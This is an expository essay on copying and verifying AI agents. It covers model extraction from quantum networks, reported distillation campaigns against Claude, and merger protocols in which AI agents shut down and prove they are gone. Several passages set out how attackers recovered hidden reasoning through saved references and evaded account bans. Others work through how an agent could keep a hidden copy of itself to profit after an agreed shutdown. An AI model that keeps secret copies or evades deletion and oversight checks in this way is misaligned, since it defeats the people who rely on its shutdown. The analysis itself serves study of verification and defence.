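For n qubits, Eve can keep her description as a density matrix, a table with 2ⁿ rows and 2ⁿ columns that contains everything needed to predict any measurement. Updating it for each operation takes about 4ⁿ steps. For four qubits, the table has only 256 entries.

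Gidney proposed this method for a brain and later tested it in a simulation of a four-qubit program designed to hide its state. The first qubit kept producing random bits, and the program flipped some of them using its own random numbers. Those bits controlled rotations of the second qubit. The second qubit influenced measurements only through the third, and the third only through the fourth, which the program rotated before measuring. Eve started with no knowledge of the state, yet her description converged on a good copy of it. The random bits did not stop her, because she saw each measurement result and each operation that followed.

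One of the three situations in which the method can fail is when part of the state never affects a measurement. If the helper's rotation in the two-qubit example is 90 degrees, k is ½, and every result is a fair coin toss that gives no information about the odds. A copy that lacks such a detail behaves just like the original. But Eve can't always tell a detail that never matters from one that will matter later, because working out whether a program will ever use a particular qubit is as hard as the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in every case. Gidney suggests that anything still unmeasured after a month probably matters little to who someone is.

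The method also fails if the agent keeps forming new entanglement with systems outside Eve's computer. Eve cannot copy half of an entangled pair, because the copy would have to match the distant half as perfectly as the original does. In Gidney's example, two brains exchange a few thousand entangled pairs whenever they meet. At the next meeting, each proves its identity by predicting the result the other will get from measuring a given pair in a given way. Unless Eve hosts both brains, the new pairs keep adding information she doesn't have, so her description never narrows to one state.

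The other obstacle is the size of Eve's table, which has about 10²⁴ entries for 40 qubits and about 10⁶⁰ for 100. Gidney suspects that no shortcut works in general, but this is a guess based on how similar problems behave. Even if he is right, a particular agent may be much easier to track, because Eve might be able to ignore some qubits or split the state into parts that barely affect one another. A 900-qubit agent that splits into 30 independent groups of 30 qubits would need 30 tables of about 10¹⁸ entries each, instead of one with about 10⁵⁴².

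An agent that doesn't keep becoming entangled with outside systems is safe from being copied by its host only if the host lacks the computing power to track its state. The no-cloning theorem protects the agent's starting state from everyone, but it doesn't guarantee that later states stay unknown. An agent that merely contains quantum information also has no proof that copying it is hard, unlike a copy-protected program.

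Eve also doesn't have to do the calculation while the agent is running. Her log of operations and results is ordinary data, so she can keep it until she has a faster computer or a better method. If the log contains enough information, she can then rebuild the agent as it was at the last recorded step, even if the agent has since destroyed its qubits and proved it.

### Imitating a quantum network from its answers

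Customers usually see only an agent's answers, but they may be able to train an imitation on them, a technique researchers call model extraction. Experiments on real quantum computers have tested it against quantum neural networks, which are circuits of adjustable rotations trained to classify inputs. The rotation angles are ordinary numbers, so the owner can copy the network freely, but the attacker knows only which class the network assigns to each input.

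Fu, Yang and Chu (2024), in *QuantumLeak*, carried out the first attack of this kind. They trained four-qubit networks to tell apart two classes of heavily compressed pictures, such as handwritten 0s and 1s, and ran the networks on a 27-qubit IBM computer. To attack them, they sent 6,000 pictures in each of three rounds spread over a day, then used the answers to train a group of imitations that decided by majority vote.

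The machine's noise made many answers wrong, but the imitations still did about as well as the originals. On the real hardware, the original classified 0s and 1s correctly 86.18 percent of the time and the imitation 86.75 percent. On the other three tasks, the gap was about 0.2 percentage points or less. These differences mean little, because the test used only 500 pictures and each counted for 0.2 points.

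The same laboratory later found that this method was less reliable than it had seemed. *CopyQNN* (Fu, Zhao and Zhang, 2025) repeated the attack on a 127-qubit IBM machine whose error rates changed during the day. With five rounds of questions instead of three, the voting method did worse than a single network trained on all the answers, and on several tasks it did no better than random guessing.

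The new method needed only 200 answers from the victim, compared with 18,000 in the earlier attack. The attacker first trained part of the imitation on unlabelled pictures from a different task, so that it already recognised useful features, then sent the victim 40 pictures, five times each. The attacker discarded the 40 percent of pictures whose answers varied least between rounds, since those answers were more often wrong, probably because noise had pushed them in the same direction each time.

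Over ten tasks, the imitations averaged 79 percent accuracy, against 70 percent for the voting method and 74 percent for the single network trained on all the answers. The results varied widely:

| Task | Voting method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 and 1 | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| Digits 6 and 7 | 59.9% | 88.9% |
| Digits 8 and 9 | 50.0% | 68.1% |
| Pullovers and dresses | 84.5% | 63.9% |
| Coats and sandals | 93.6% | 94.8% |

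The average probably overstates how well the new method works, since Fu and colleagues chose to discard 40 percent after comparing results from ten settings. Both attacks also worked best when the imitation used the same circuit design as the victim, which a real attacker would have to guess.

More importantly, both experiments measured the imitation's accuracy rather than its agreement with the original. Two networks can each be 80 percent accurate while making completely different mistakes, so a network that classifies digits well may have learned about digits without learning much about the network it was meant to copy. Still, the experiments show that a model's abilities can be copied from its answers even when it runs on quantum hardware.

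### Distilling a large language model

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. AI companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Others can use it to copy a competitor's abilities without permission, as they have in several large campaigns.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

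In a later, much larger case, operators affiliated with Alibaba collected over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). At its peak, the campaign collected nearly 3 million a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. The operators added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before its final answer. They then turned the transcripts into training examples for Alibaba's Qwen models, including versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another group.

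Some attackers recovered reasoning that Anthropic had tried to hide. Claude's interface returned a coded reference that a later request could use to look up the full reasoning. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions, and got Claude to turn the references back into text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a similar operation against its own models, in which the operators obtained protected reasoning without breaking any encryption. Gidney's point about quantum states also applies here, because information that a system has to use is hard to hide from someone who can keep making the system use it.

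Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls against China, so it has an interest in how people see the campaigns. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. But three US government agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, have since made the same kind of accusation in a joint advisory (2026). It names Alibaba and five other companies, and lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the models they targeted.

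The number of exchanges measures how much data Alibaba collected, not how closely Qwen came to resemble Claude. Anthropic's own research found that a student model can gain abilities in subjects the transcripts barely mention, because it picks up general reasoning skill. Anthropic also says that the safeguards against misuse do not carry over, so a distilled model may be able to do much of what the original can without the same limits.

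A model's owner can make distillation harder. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence by October 2026 suggested that new methods had cut the data collected from Claude by around 90 to 99 percent. A campaign the size of Alibaba's would still collect between 1.5 and 15 million exchanges. Such defences also depend on an owner who controls access and wants to prevent copying, whereas an agent that wanted a successor could answer all the questions.

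### How close an imitation must be

Whether an imitation counts as a copy depends on what someone wants to prevent. Different methods of copying preserve different things:

| Method | Answers | Goals | Memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring a backup | Same | Same | Up to the date of the backup |
| Inferring the state as host | Same | Same | All that affect behaviour |
| Distillation | Similar on the tasks sampled | Not necessarily | Only what the answers revealed |
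| Giving another agent the same instructions | May differ | Same, as far as the instructions state them | None |

The easiest test of a copy is whether its answers match the original's. Cryptographers' definitions of copy-protection mostly rely on this test, which is why learnable functions cannot be protected. But a sample of answers can miss rare behaviour. Suppose an agent acts on a secret instruction only when it receives a particular kind of message, which makes up one in a billion of the messages it gets. Someone who collected 151 million typical exchanges would have only a 14 percent chance of seeing that behaviour at least once. An imitation built from those exchanges could pass almost any test and still lack the secret instruction.

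A rival would probably care more about goals. If an agent promised to stop competing, an imitation that competed just as well would break the bargain, even if it worded every email differently. Making such an imitation might not require copying the agent. If the agent's goal was to maximise one company's profits, the company could give the same goal to any capable model in a sentence. The goal would survive the destruction of every copy of the agent, because the people who chose it would still remember it.

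Some goals are harder to write down. An agent may have learned from millions of examples how to trade profit against risk or honesty against advantage, and perhaps nobody can state the rule it follows. Reproducing those goals would take the agent's parameters or a large record of its choices. The distillation campaigns don't show how well such a record would work, because the attackers wanted Claude's skills and had little reason to collect examples of its restraint.

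Memories and commitments matter most to people who have made agreements with the agent. A distilled imitation might negotiate as skilfully as the original but have no record of a private deal that the original never mentioned in its answers. A restored backup would have a record of every deal made before it was saved. Neither would hold the current one-shot signing key, so neither could sign in the original's place.

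An agreement that forbids copies therefore has to define what counts as a copy. A ban only on programs with the same parameters allows a distilled imitation, but a ban on anything with the same goals may cover the company that built the agent.

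## Two agents that merge: what each would have to prove

Suppose that A and B, agents working for rival firms, agree to hand their resources to a successor they build together, and then to shut down. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a message to the SL4 mailing list, compared two AIs in this position to two companies. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because neither knows what the other knows. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the merged company must keep its managers from pursuing interests of their own.

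Dai argued that two AIs could merge by building a third AI to pursue a weighted average of their goals and giving it all their information and physical assets. Each would only need to check the new AI during its construction, which seemed much easier than finding out what program an existing AI was running.

### Building the successor together

Tim Freeman, writing on the same list, proposed a way for A to prove to B what program it runs. A agrees to let a new agent replace it. Both sides monitor the construction and see for themselves that the new agent will run the agreed program. A then gives the new agent all its resources and shuts down. Dai later pointed out that this becomes a merger if B does the same:

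1. A and B bargain over the successor's program.
2. They build the successor at a site that both can monitor.
3. Each transfers its resources to the successor.
4. A and B shut down.

The successor's program can remove the risk of transferring first in step 3. If only one agent transfers, the successor acts exactly as that agent would have. It pursues the compromise only if both transfer. In a simple two-player model, a joint machine can enforce any bargain that gives each side at least what it could secure alone.

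That model assumes that A and B have no moves left after the transfer. The successor can notice a missing transfer and respond to it, but it can't see whether A or B kept a backup. A no longer has a data centre after handing it over, but it still has any information it hands over, including the file that contains A.

Each agent can gain by keeping a hidden copy, even one that controls very little. Suppose A and B start with 100 units of resources each, and their successor can turn every unit it receives into 1.2 because it no longer has to compete. It spends half the total on each agent's goals, so each side gets 120 units. Now suppose A keeps a hidden copy with 10 units. The successor turns the remaining 190 into 228 and spends 114 on each side's goals. The copy adds its 10 to A's side, so A's goals get 124 and B's get 114. Each unit A withholds reduces the successor's spending on A's goals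 by 0.6 but gives the copy 1 to spend on them. B has the same incentive, and if both withhold everything, each side gets only 100.

In the forum discussion *How could AIs see each other's source code*, one contributor suggests that A could keep detailed logs for B to audit. These might convince B that a certain program is running, but they would not show that nothing else is running. If B knew how much computing power A had, it could try to rule out other programs by giving A puzzles that use up its spare capacity. For example, if the agreed program uses 60 percent of A's hardware, B could fill the other 40 percent with puzzles that are slow to solve and quick to check. Another contributor objects that A could make its hardware look slower than it is, or solve the puzzles by a faster method. The puzzles also can't detect a copy stored on a disk, because it uses no computing power until someone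 starts it.

No published work appears to apply certified deletion, copy-protection or one-shot signatures to merging agents, so we have to infer from their definitions what they would prove in a merger. We need only consider what agent A would have to prove to agent B, because B would have to prove the same to A. Much depends on how A came to exist and who prepared its quantum state.

### If A encodes itself

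Suppose A is an ordinary program. It encrypts its own parameters and memory into qubits, measures the qubits as certified deletion requires, and sends B the certificate. B learns nothing from the certificate about the file that A started from.

A valid deletion certificate from A doesn't show that A had any qubits, because whoever prepares the ciphertext can write down a valid certificate without measuring anything. B could prevent this forgery by preparing the qubits itself and keeping the bases secret. A valid certificate would then show that A had destroyed B's qubits, but destroying them would not delete A's file.

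Suppose B thinks there is a 30 percent chance that A has kept a copy. B shouldn't change that estimate after seeing the certificate, because A could have produced the certificate whether or not it had kept a copy.

Copy-protection and secure software leasing also fail here, because an agent that encodes itself is its own vendor and can keep the original. B could ask A for its parameters and do the encoding itself, but then B would have a copy of A too.

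### If a trusted maker issued A

A certificate is much stronger evidence if A has never had its own code. Suppose a maker, M, creates A as a protected quantum program and delivers one state to the machine where A runs. At shutdown, A's host deletes the state, and B checks the certificate with M's help or with a public verification program.

If the scheme covers a program like A, which no current theorem guarantees for a general-purpose agent, B now knows that no working copy made from that state remains. Any doubt left is mostly about M. B must trust M in four ways:

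- M issued only one state.
- M destroyed the ordinary program and the random choices it used to encode it.
- M will not help A or A's firm to make another.
- The state really contained A, and not a harmless program that M or A's firm was willing to lose.

If B thinks there is a 2 percent chance that M kept its file and would share it, the certificate brings the chance that a copy of A survives down from 30 percent to roughly 2 percent.

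But M's claim to have destroyed its file is the same kind of claim that A couldn't prove. If M's own software were issued as a protected program, whoever made that program would have the same problem.

The firm that developed A is a poor choice of maker because it is B's rival and has the most to gain from keeping a copy. A neutral maker would be better, but M has to train A itself, because if the firm trained A and sent M the finished parameters for encoding, it could keep a copy of them. M must then account for every intermediate version saved during training and every machine that held one. A maker that did this for many agents would also be an attractive target, since a thief who broke into its training system once could copy all of them.

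Moving the trust to M can still help. M may have no stake in the bargain, and it may have a reputation to lose or accept liability if a second A turns up. B can also check M's record before relying on it. But Dai pointed out a limit to this kind of solution. Minds that can't merge might still agree to modify themselves to share the same goals, with a trusted third party checking that they did. As such groups combine, there may eventually be only two left, with no third party to check them.

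### Testing a protected agent before the merger

Months may pass between A's creation and its shutdown, and a certificate arrives only at the end. M might want to check before then, without destroying A, that nobody has stolen anything from A's host. Goyal and Raizes designed proofs of no intrusion for this kind of check. These proofs let a client with only an ordinary computer test whether anyone has stolen data from a quantum server, and the data survives the test.

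Their main scheme protects an encrypted file m. The server stores a coset state, the kind of superposition used in copy-protection, built on a secret subspace S with shifts x and z. It also stores an ordinary encryption of S and of m ⊕ z, so that z masks the file. Someone with the decryption key can learn S, measure the coset state in the Hadamard basis to find z, and remove the mask. To test the server, the client does the following:

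1. The client picks a random larger subspace T that contains S. It sends encrypted instructions that make the server prepare a second coset state on T, with new random shifts x′ and z′. Only the client learns the shifts, and the server doesn't learn T.
2. The server XORs its stored state into the second state, measures the second state in the computational basis, and sends the result v.
3. The client XORs v with x′ and checks that the answer lies in T shifted by x.

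The four-qubit coset state from the section on copy-protection shows how the check works. Its strings are 0101, 1101, 0011 and 1011. Let T contain all strings whose second and third bits are equal. Shifting T by x = 0101 gives all strings whose second and third bits differ. If x′ is 0100 and the server replies 1110, the client computes 1110 ⊕ 0100 = 1010. The second and third bits of 1010 differ, so the server passes.

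The test preserves the file because XORing a member of S into an equal superposition over T only rearranges the superposition. The reply v therefore doesn't reveal which string in the stored state produced it. The test changes only the signs in the stored state, in a way that depends on z′. The client sends an encrypted correction, and the file still decrypts properly.

In this small example, half of all four-bit strings would pass. If T contained 2¹⁵⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings, a guess would pass less than once in 10¹⁵ attempts. The client uses a new x′ each time, so a server that has given its state away can't replay an old reply. Once the server passes, a hacker can't recover the file from anything they took earlier, even with the client's keys and unlimited computing power. The scheme assumes only that fully homomorphic encryption resists quantum computers. A simpler version, in which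 the server runs an obfuscated program on its state and reads out a secret message, needs indistinguishability obfuscation (iO).

The proof holds even if the server plans the theft with the hacker from the start, as long as neither has the computing power to break the encryption before the last test. But the client has to be honest, because it prepared the ciphertext, knows S and x, and had the file in readable form before encrypting it. A proof of no intrusion therefore protects an owner against a custodian, whereas in a merger B suspects the owner. If A left an encrypted copy of itself with a storage company that passed every test, A would know that the company had leaked nothing, but B would still not know whether A had other copies.

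The tests run in the right direction if the client is a trusted maker. M could test A's host every week, and B would learn from a failed test, before the merger, that something had gone missing. The main scheme covers only an encrypted file, which can't act. Goyal and Raizes also built tests for decryption keys and for signing keys that a delegating party issues. They think similar tests are possible for essentially any unclonable object, which would include a protected program, but they have not built one for a general-purpose agent.

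B may also want to know where A is. Ordinary quantum position verification shows only that somebody is at the stated place, so a team of cheats could pass by posting one member at each place the verifiers test. *How To Track Qubits Through Space and Time* (Bartusek, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger guarantee called localization, which means that a particular quantum state must be at the stated place at the stated time and nowhere else.

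In the simplest version, two verifiers stand at equal distances on either side of the machine, which holds one part of an entangled state they prepared. The verifiers send it one random string each at the same moment. The machine combines the strings, uses them and its state to get two passwords from an obfuscated program, and replies at once. If the verifiers are each 300 kilometres away, light takes a millisecond each way, so both must receive the reply within two milliseconds of sending their strings. At any other place, one of the strings would arrive too late. The test leaves the state intact, so the verifiers can repeat it to track the state along a route.

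Bartusek and colleagues extended this to the ability to compute a secret function. B could use such a test just before the shutdown to confirm that A's program was on the agreed machine and that A's firm couldn't run it elsewhere. The proof treats the obfuscated program as a black box. The verifiers also prepare the quantum state and know how to make another, so the test doesn't reduce the need to trust M.

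### If nobody holds the recipe

Several parties could take M's place, each holding only part of the information needed to make A. Secure multiparty quantum computation lets people who don't trust one another run a quantum computation together, so that each learns only the output meant for them. To solve B's problem, it would have to do all of the following:

- Create A, and not merely encode it. If someone supplies A's parameters as an ordinary file, that file survives. The training has to take place inside the joint computation, so that the finished parameters never exist in readable form.
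- Hide the parameters and the encoding choices even from participants who cheat and pool their records.
- Deliver one quantum state to A's host, along with a program that lets anyone check a deletion certificate without learning how to make the state.
- Show that the state contains the agent the participants agreed to create.
- Prevent the participants from running the same computation again to make a second A.

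One-shot signing keys meet a version of the last requirement, because their maker gets a different key each time and nobody accepts a later key in place of the first. This doesn't work for an agent, because a second encoding of the same program would be a different quantum state but would negotiate and pursue goals exactly as the first did. So the joint computation has to keep the program itself secret, and at least one participant has to destroy its share of the inputs.

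B no longer has to trust everyone who took part. With five participants and a 10 percent chance that each kept its share and would collude, the chance that all five did is one in 100,000 if their decisions are independent. They may not be, since all five might use the same flawed software or depend on the same government.

How many participants must be honest depends on what else B will assume. If one honest participant is to be enough, secrecy has to rest on a computational assumption, because two parties with unlimited computing power can't in general hide their inputs from each other. If that assumption later fails, someone who kept a full record of the computation might recover the recipe. If a majority are honest, protocols can avoid such assumptions.

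Part of the work may not need quantum equipment. In the first step of Goyal and Raizes's test, a client with an ordinary computer makes a server prepare a coset state on a subspace that the server never learns. The server holds the state, but only the client knows its full description. In principle, several parties could share the client's role through ordinary secure computation, so that none of them knew the whole description. But this prepares a random coset state, which is only one ingredient of a protected agent.

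Joint creation also has to happen when A is first made, probably before A and B have heard of each other. Unless B's firm took part, B has to trust someone who did. The method fits the successor better because A and B are both present when they build it. They could create it in a joint computation that left neither firm able to make a second one alone. If the successor later joined another merger, it could offer a certificate that neither of its original makers could undermine without the other's help.

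Nor does a secret recipe stop A's host from inferring A's state, or training an imitation, from a record of what A does.

### If B tolerates copies and controls the resources

B could give up on proving that A is gone and ask only that any surviving copy have nothing to work with. A's accounts, machines and contracts would obey a chain of one-shot signing keys, which even A can't duplicate. The merger would then go as follows:

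1. A and B each list the resources that their keys control. Banks, computing providers and other registrars confirm that they accept no other password or key for them.
2. A and B build the successor at a monitored site, where it generates its own key pair and publishes the public key.
3. A signs a transfer to the successor that takes effect only if B signs a matching one by a deadline. If B doesn't, control goes to a fresh key that A has already generated. B signs the same kind of message.
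4. The registrars record both transfers and from then on obey only the successor.

Signing uses up a key, so without the deadline clause in step 3, A could lose its resources if B changed its mind. The clause requires a public record to show whether both signatures arrived in time, whereas a simple chain of payments needs no such record. The registrars should also keep their own record of the handover. If someone broke the signature scheme ten years later and forged a different message under A's old key, that record would show that the successor had already taken over.

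B can verify much of this arrangement because a transfer of control leaves evidence, unlike the absence of a copy. In the earlier example, A can't withhold 10 of its 100 listed units. A's copy can only use what A never listed, such as a machine rented under another name. If that is worth 1 unit, cheating brings A's goals 0.4 units instead of 4. *How could AIs see each other's source code* includes a similar argument that the original agents wouldn't need to shut down, because the successor would outcompete them. That depends on how much the originals have left. It also matters whether a small agent could do serious damage with A's knowledge alone, such as by publishing B's secrets.

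The successor's program could also penalize cheating. Another contributor compares such bargains to a hostage exchange in which each side brings extra hostages, so that it would lose more by betrayal than it could gain. A and B have no hostages after they shut down, but the successor is still pursuing their goals. They could program it to stop pursuing A's goals if it finds a copy of A. In the example with 10 hidden units, discovery would cut the total for A's goals from 124 units to 10. Keeping the copy would then lower the expected total for A's goals if the chance of discovery were above about 3.5 percent.

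This penalty creates a danger, because B's firm could build a lookalike of A and let the successor find it. The successor would need strong evidence that A or its firm had kept the copy, and an ordinary program contains no evidence of who copied it.

A legal version of this arrangement needs no quantum equipment. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes an "algorithmic corporation" that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name, and it would own the resources its AIs need, including computing power. Its AIs would have a strong incentive to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. If A and B each ran one, they could merge the two corporations and put the successor in charge. A leftover copy of A would still have A's old goals, so the successor would have good reason to keep it out. But passwords and ordinary signing keys can leak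 to a copy, and the successor would then depend on a court to reverse whatever the copy did. Even so, a court can reverse those actions, while nobody can restore a quantum key after its hardware fails.

### What B would know in each case

The table shows what B would learn at the end of the merger. The entries for an A issued by a maker or created jointly are based on the assumption that copy-protection and certified deletion can be extended to a general-purpose agent.

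| How A is set up | What B can verify | What could survive | Whom B must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A encodes itself | At most, that A destroyed some qubits | A's original file, earlier backups, logs, imitations, a separate agent with the same goals | A |
| A trusted maker issues A | No working copy made from the issued state remains | The maker's file and training backups, logs, imitations, a separate agent with the same goals | The maker, for everything since training began |
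| A joint computation creates A | No working copy made from the issued state remains, and no participant could make another alone | Logs, imitations, a separate agent with the same goals, and the recipe if enough participants colluded | At least one participant and a computational assumption, or a majority of participants |
| An unclonable key controls A's resources | The listed resources obey only the successor | All copies, backups, logs and imitations, a separate agent with the same goals, and unlisted resources | The registrars, and whoever set up the signature scheme |

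Logs, imitations and separate agents with the same goals appear in every row, and they are more useful in combination. A's firm could give a capable model the instructions it once gave A, along with the log of everything A had seen and done. The result might be close enough to A to break the bargain, even though nobody had copied any qubits. Only the last arrangement limits what such an agent could do, because the agent would also lack the key.

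Tamper-resistant hardware gives B something close to the trusted-maker arrangement. In remote attestation, a secure chip uses a secret key installed at the factory to sign a statement of which program it has loaded. If A had been trained and run only inside such chips, and the chips were designed never to release its parameters, a signed statement that they had erased A would be good evidence that A was gone. This works for any program, including a general-purpose agent that no copy-protection theorem covers, and A can remain ordinary software. B has to trust the chip's manufacturer as well as whoever trained A, and has to believe that nobody has opened a chip. If that trust is misplaced, someone who extracts A's parameters gets an ordinary file and may leave no trace, and someone who extracts the chip's signing key can also forge the statement of erasure. With a quantum program, by contrast,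 a dishonest host can't make a perfect copy of an unknown state even with full access to the hardware. Two agents with access to both technologies might keep a quantum signing key inside a secure device, so that a thief who opened the device could steal the key but not leave a working duplicate behind.

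## What has been built, and what a quantum agent would need

A quantum signing key locked inside a secure device is useful only if the device can store the key's quantum state until the agent needs to sign. Experimenters can already prepare and measure the single qubits that the simplest deletion and encryption schemes use. Storing those qubits is much harder, and the schemes that protect signing keys and programs also need large quantum computers that make almost no errors.

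### Deleting single photons

*High-Dimensional Quantum Certified Deletion* (Hufnagel, Broadbent and Karimi, 2023) reported the first experiment on certified deletion. The experiment implemented Broadbent and Islam's scheme with single photons whose wavefronts twist like a corkscrew. The two directions of twist represented 0 and 1, and equal superpositions of them formed the Hadamard basis.

A dishonest Bob who wants both the message and a valid certificate is in the same position as an eavesdropper on quantum key distribution, in which two people use the same kinds of states to agree on a secret key. In both cases, gaining information about one basis causes errors in the other. Hufnagel and colleagues could therefore take the highest tolerable error rate from existing proofs. They also tested photons with four and eight possible twists, which carry more information and tolerate more errors:

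| States per photon | Measured error rate | Highest tolerable rate | Message bits per photon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96% | 11.00% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 2.4% | 18.93% | 1.60 |
| 8 | 7.2% | 24.70% | 1.85 |

The source produced about 22,000 photons a second, but only about 1,000 a second got through the equipment. The last column counts only photons that Bob detected.

The experiment had no quantum memory, so Bob had to read or delete each photon as it arrived. Hufnagel and colleagues suggest that, within this limit, Alice could keep sending Bob new software licences, and Bob could delete each one and prove it until he wanted to use one. An agent that must hold sealed data for a month before deleting it needs quantum memory.

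Even an error rate of 0.96 percent is too high for some of the newer schemes. Bartusek and Khurana's scheme requires every check bit to be correct. With 64 check qubits, an honest Bob with this equipment would pass about 54 percent of the time. With the roughly 1,400 a cautious verifier would want, he would pass about once in 700,000 attempts. Alice must either tolerate some errors, as she can in the scheme that Hufnagel and colleagues tested, or use qubits protected by error correction.

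### Quantum money in a cloud of atoms

Mamann, Nieddu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum cryptography integrating an optical quantum memory*, added the missing storage step to Wiesner's quantum money. Their bank encoded random bits in the polarisation of very weak laser pulses. A cloud of laser-cooled caesium atoms absorbed each pulse, stored its state for one microsecond and re-emitted the pulse when a control laser switched on. A vendor then measured the pulse in a random basis and sent the result to the bank.

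The memory returned about 77 percent of the light. It has to return more than half, because a forger could otherwise divide the qubits of one note between two notes and blame the missing qubits on losses. Forgers could also exploit pulses that contain more than one photon, by keeping one photon and passing on another. At an average of one photon per pulse, about 26 percent of pulses contain two or more. Mamann and colleagues allowed for such attacks when they calculated the highest safe error rate. The measured error rate was 0.78 percent, about 20 standard deviations below that limit. Without storage, the rate was 0.36 percent.

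They calculated that the scheme would stay secure for up to 6 microseconds of storage. Light travels only 1.2 kilometres through optical fibre in that time. Other techniques could extend the lifetime of this kind of memory to a sizeable fraction of a second.

The experiment also never stored a complete banknote. The bank sent a sequence of 28 states, one every 35 microseconds, so each state had left the memory long before the next arrived. It repeated the sequence 4,000 times to collect enough data. A real note would need a memory that holds all its qubits at once.

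### How long a stored state survives

Some materials preserve quantum states for much longer. In *Practical quantum tokens*, Kukharchyk, Boche and colleagues (2026) cite a record coherence time of up to 18 hours for the nuclear spins of rare-earth ions in a crystal. Coherence time is how long a superposition keeps the phase between its parts. Storing a photon's state in the crystal and retrieving it reliably is harder. The review *Long-lived quantum memories with rare-earth ions doped in crystals* (2026) describes a 2013 experiment that stored light for one minute in a crystal containing praseodymium. Crystals containing europium should allow much longer storage, since their spins can take around 23 days to lose their energy at 2 degrees above absolute zero.

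Even an 18-hour coherence time is short for an agent. If the phase decays exponentially, a qubit measured in the Hadamard basis after an hour gives the wrong result 2.7 percent of the time. The error rate passes 11 percent after about four and a half hours and reaches 32 percent after 18. A certificate produced after a month would be random.

The long-lived crystals also store light, whereas superconducting quantum processors work with microwaves. Kukharchyk and colleagues put the record for electron spins that store microwave signals in silicon at about 2 seconds. They call the memory the "key and unsolved challenge" in building quantum tokens.

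A payment scheme called S-money avoids the need to store quantum states. The parties use a short quantum link to exchange ordinary keys, then rely on trusted representatives at several places, and on the speed-of-light limit on signals, to stop anyone from spending the same token twice. Experimenters have demonstrated the scheme, but two agents that distrust each other may not have a network of trusted representatives.

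Longer storage generally requires error correction, which spreads one qubit's information over many physical qubits and repeatedly repairs errors without reading the information. The protected unit, called a logical qubit, could in principle last as long as the machine keeps running, but a power failure would destroy it.

### Encrypted backups of a quantum state

An agent that loses its quantum signing key loses its authority, so a backup would be useful. Koji Yamaguchi and Achim Kempf showed in *Encrypted Qubits Can Be Cloned*, published in *Physical Review Letters* in January 2026, that a limited kind of backup is possible. Their method turns one unknown qubit into any number of encrypted clones, along with a quantum decryption key made of further qubits. A version has run on a 156-qubit IBM processor.

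Any one of the clones can be decrypted to recover the original state, but this requires the key and uses it up, so the other clones can no longer be decrypted. The no-cloning theorem forbids two separate groups of qubits from each containing everything needed to rebuild an unknown state, but it allows two groups that overlap. Here each group consists of one clone and the key, so the groups overlap in the key. The key is itself an unknown quantum state, so nobody can copy it before using it.

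An agent could leave encrypted clones of its signing key in ten data centres and recover the key even if nine were lost. It could restore only one working key, so the encrypted clones would not help it break an agreement. However, the decryption key needs a reliable quantum memory too.

### Sending a neural network as weak light

The experiments so far protect random bits. Sulimany, Vadlamani and colleagues (2024), in *Quantum-secure multiparty deep learning*, designed a way to protect the parameters of a neural network while someone else uses it. A server owns the network's weights, the numbers learned in training, and a client has private data to run through it. For each row of weights, the protocol works as follows:

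1. The server sends the weights as a train of laser pulses, setting the strength and phase of each pulse according to the weights. Each pulse contains about four photons on average.
2. The client makes the pulses interfere so that one output contains the sum of the weights multiplied by the client's data.
3. The client amplifies that output, measures part of it and puts the rest back. It then reverses the interference and returns the light.
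4. The server measures how much noise the client has added.

Laser light has a minimum amount of quantum noise, so the client can't measure every pulse precisely and then send back perfect replacements. If the client amplifies the output by a factor G, an honest reading adds noise to pulse i of

η_i = (2 − 2/G) x_i²

in units of the light's natural noise. Here x_i is the client's data for that pulse, scaled so that the squares add up to 1. With G = 3, the total added noise is 4/3 units. Spread over 392 pulses, that is about 0.003 units each. A client that fully measured a single pulse and replaced it would add almost 2 units to that pulse. From the noise it finds, the server calculates an upper limit on how much the client could have learned about each weight.

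Sulimany and colleagues tested the design in a computer simulation, not with real light. Their network recognised handwritten digits with more than 96 percent accuracy, compared with 98 percent for an ordinary digital version. It leaked less than 0.1 bits per weight, or at most about 62,000 bits across its roughly 620,000 weights. A copy that stores each weight in eight bits takes about 5 million bits.

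Losses weaken the guarantee, because a dishonest client could keep some of the light and pass it off as fibre loss. In a city network that loses up to three-quarters of the light, the limit on the leak rises to 4 bits per weight. That may be enough for a working copy, since Sulimany and colleagues note that the best compression methods need only about 1 bit per weight. The leak shrinks as layers get wider, so large models would be better protected. But the published limit covers only clients that attack each pulse separately, not a client that uses a quantum memory and a quantum computer to measure many pulses together.

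This design would let a company's agent run on a rival's data without leaving its weights behind. A large agent would run slowly, because the server has to send all the weights again for every pass through the network. With 10¹² weights, two per pulse and ten billion pulses a second, one pass would take 50 seconds, and a language model makes roughly one pass for each word it writes. Current optical circuits can also combine only a few dozen pulses at a time. As with leasing, the owner keeps an ordinary copy.

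### A circuit for one-shot signatures

In June 2026, Muraleedharan and colleagues published the first complete quantum circuits for one-shot signatures. They counted the logical qubits and gates (operations) a machine would need, but did not report running the circuits on hardware. The table shows the resources needed to sign a single bit. The last column shows approximately how many steps a quantum search would need to find a forged signature.

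| Security parameter λ | Public key | Logical qubits | Gates to make a key | Gates to sign | Steps to forge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 bits | 206 | 226,000 | 311,000 | 4 |
| 6 | 60 bits | 745 | 19 million | 24 million | 2³⁰ |
| 8 | 112 bits | 1,256 | 196 million | 214 million | 2⁵⁶ |
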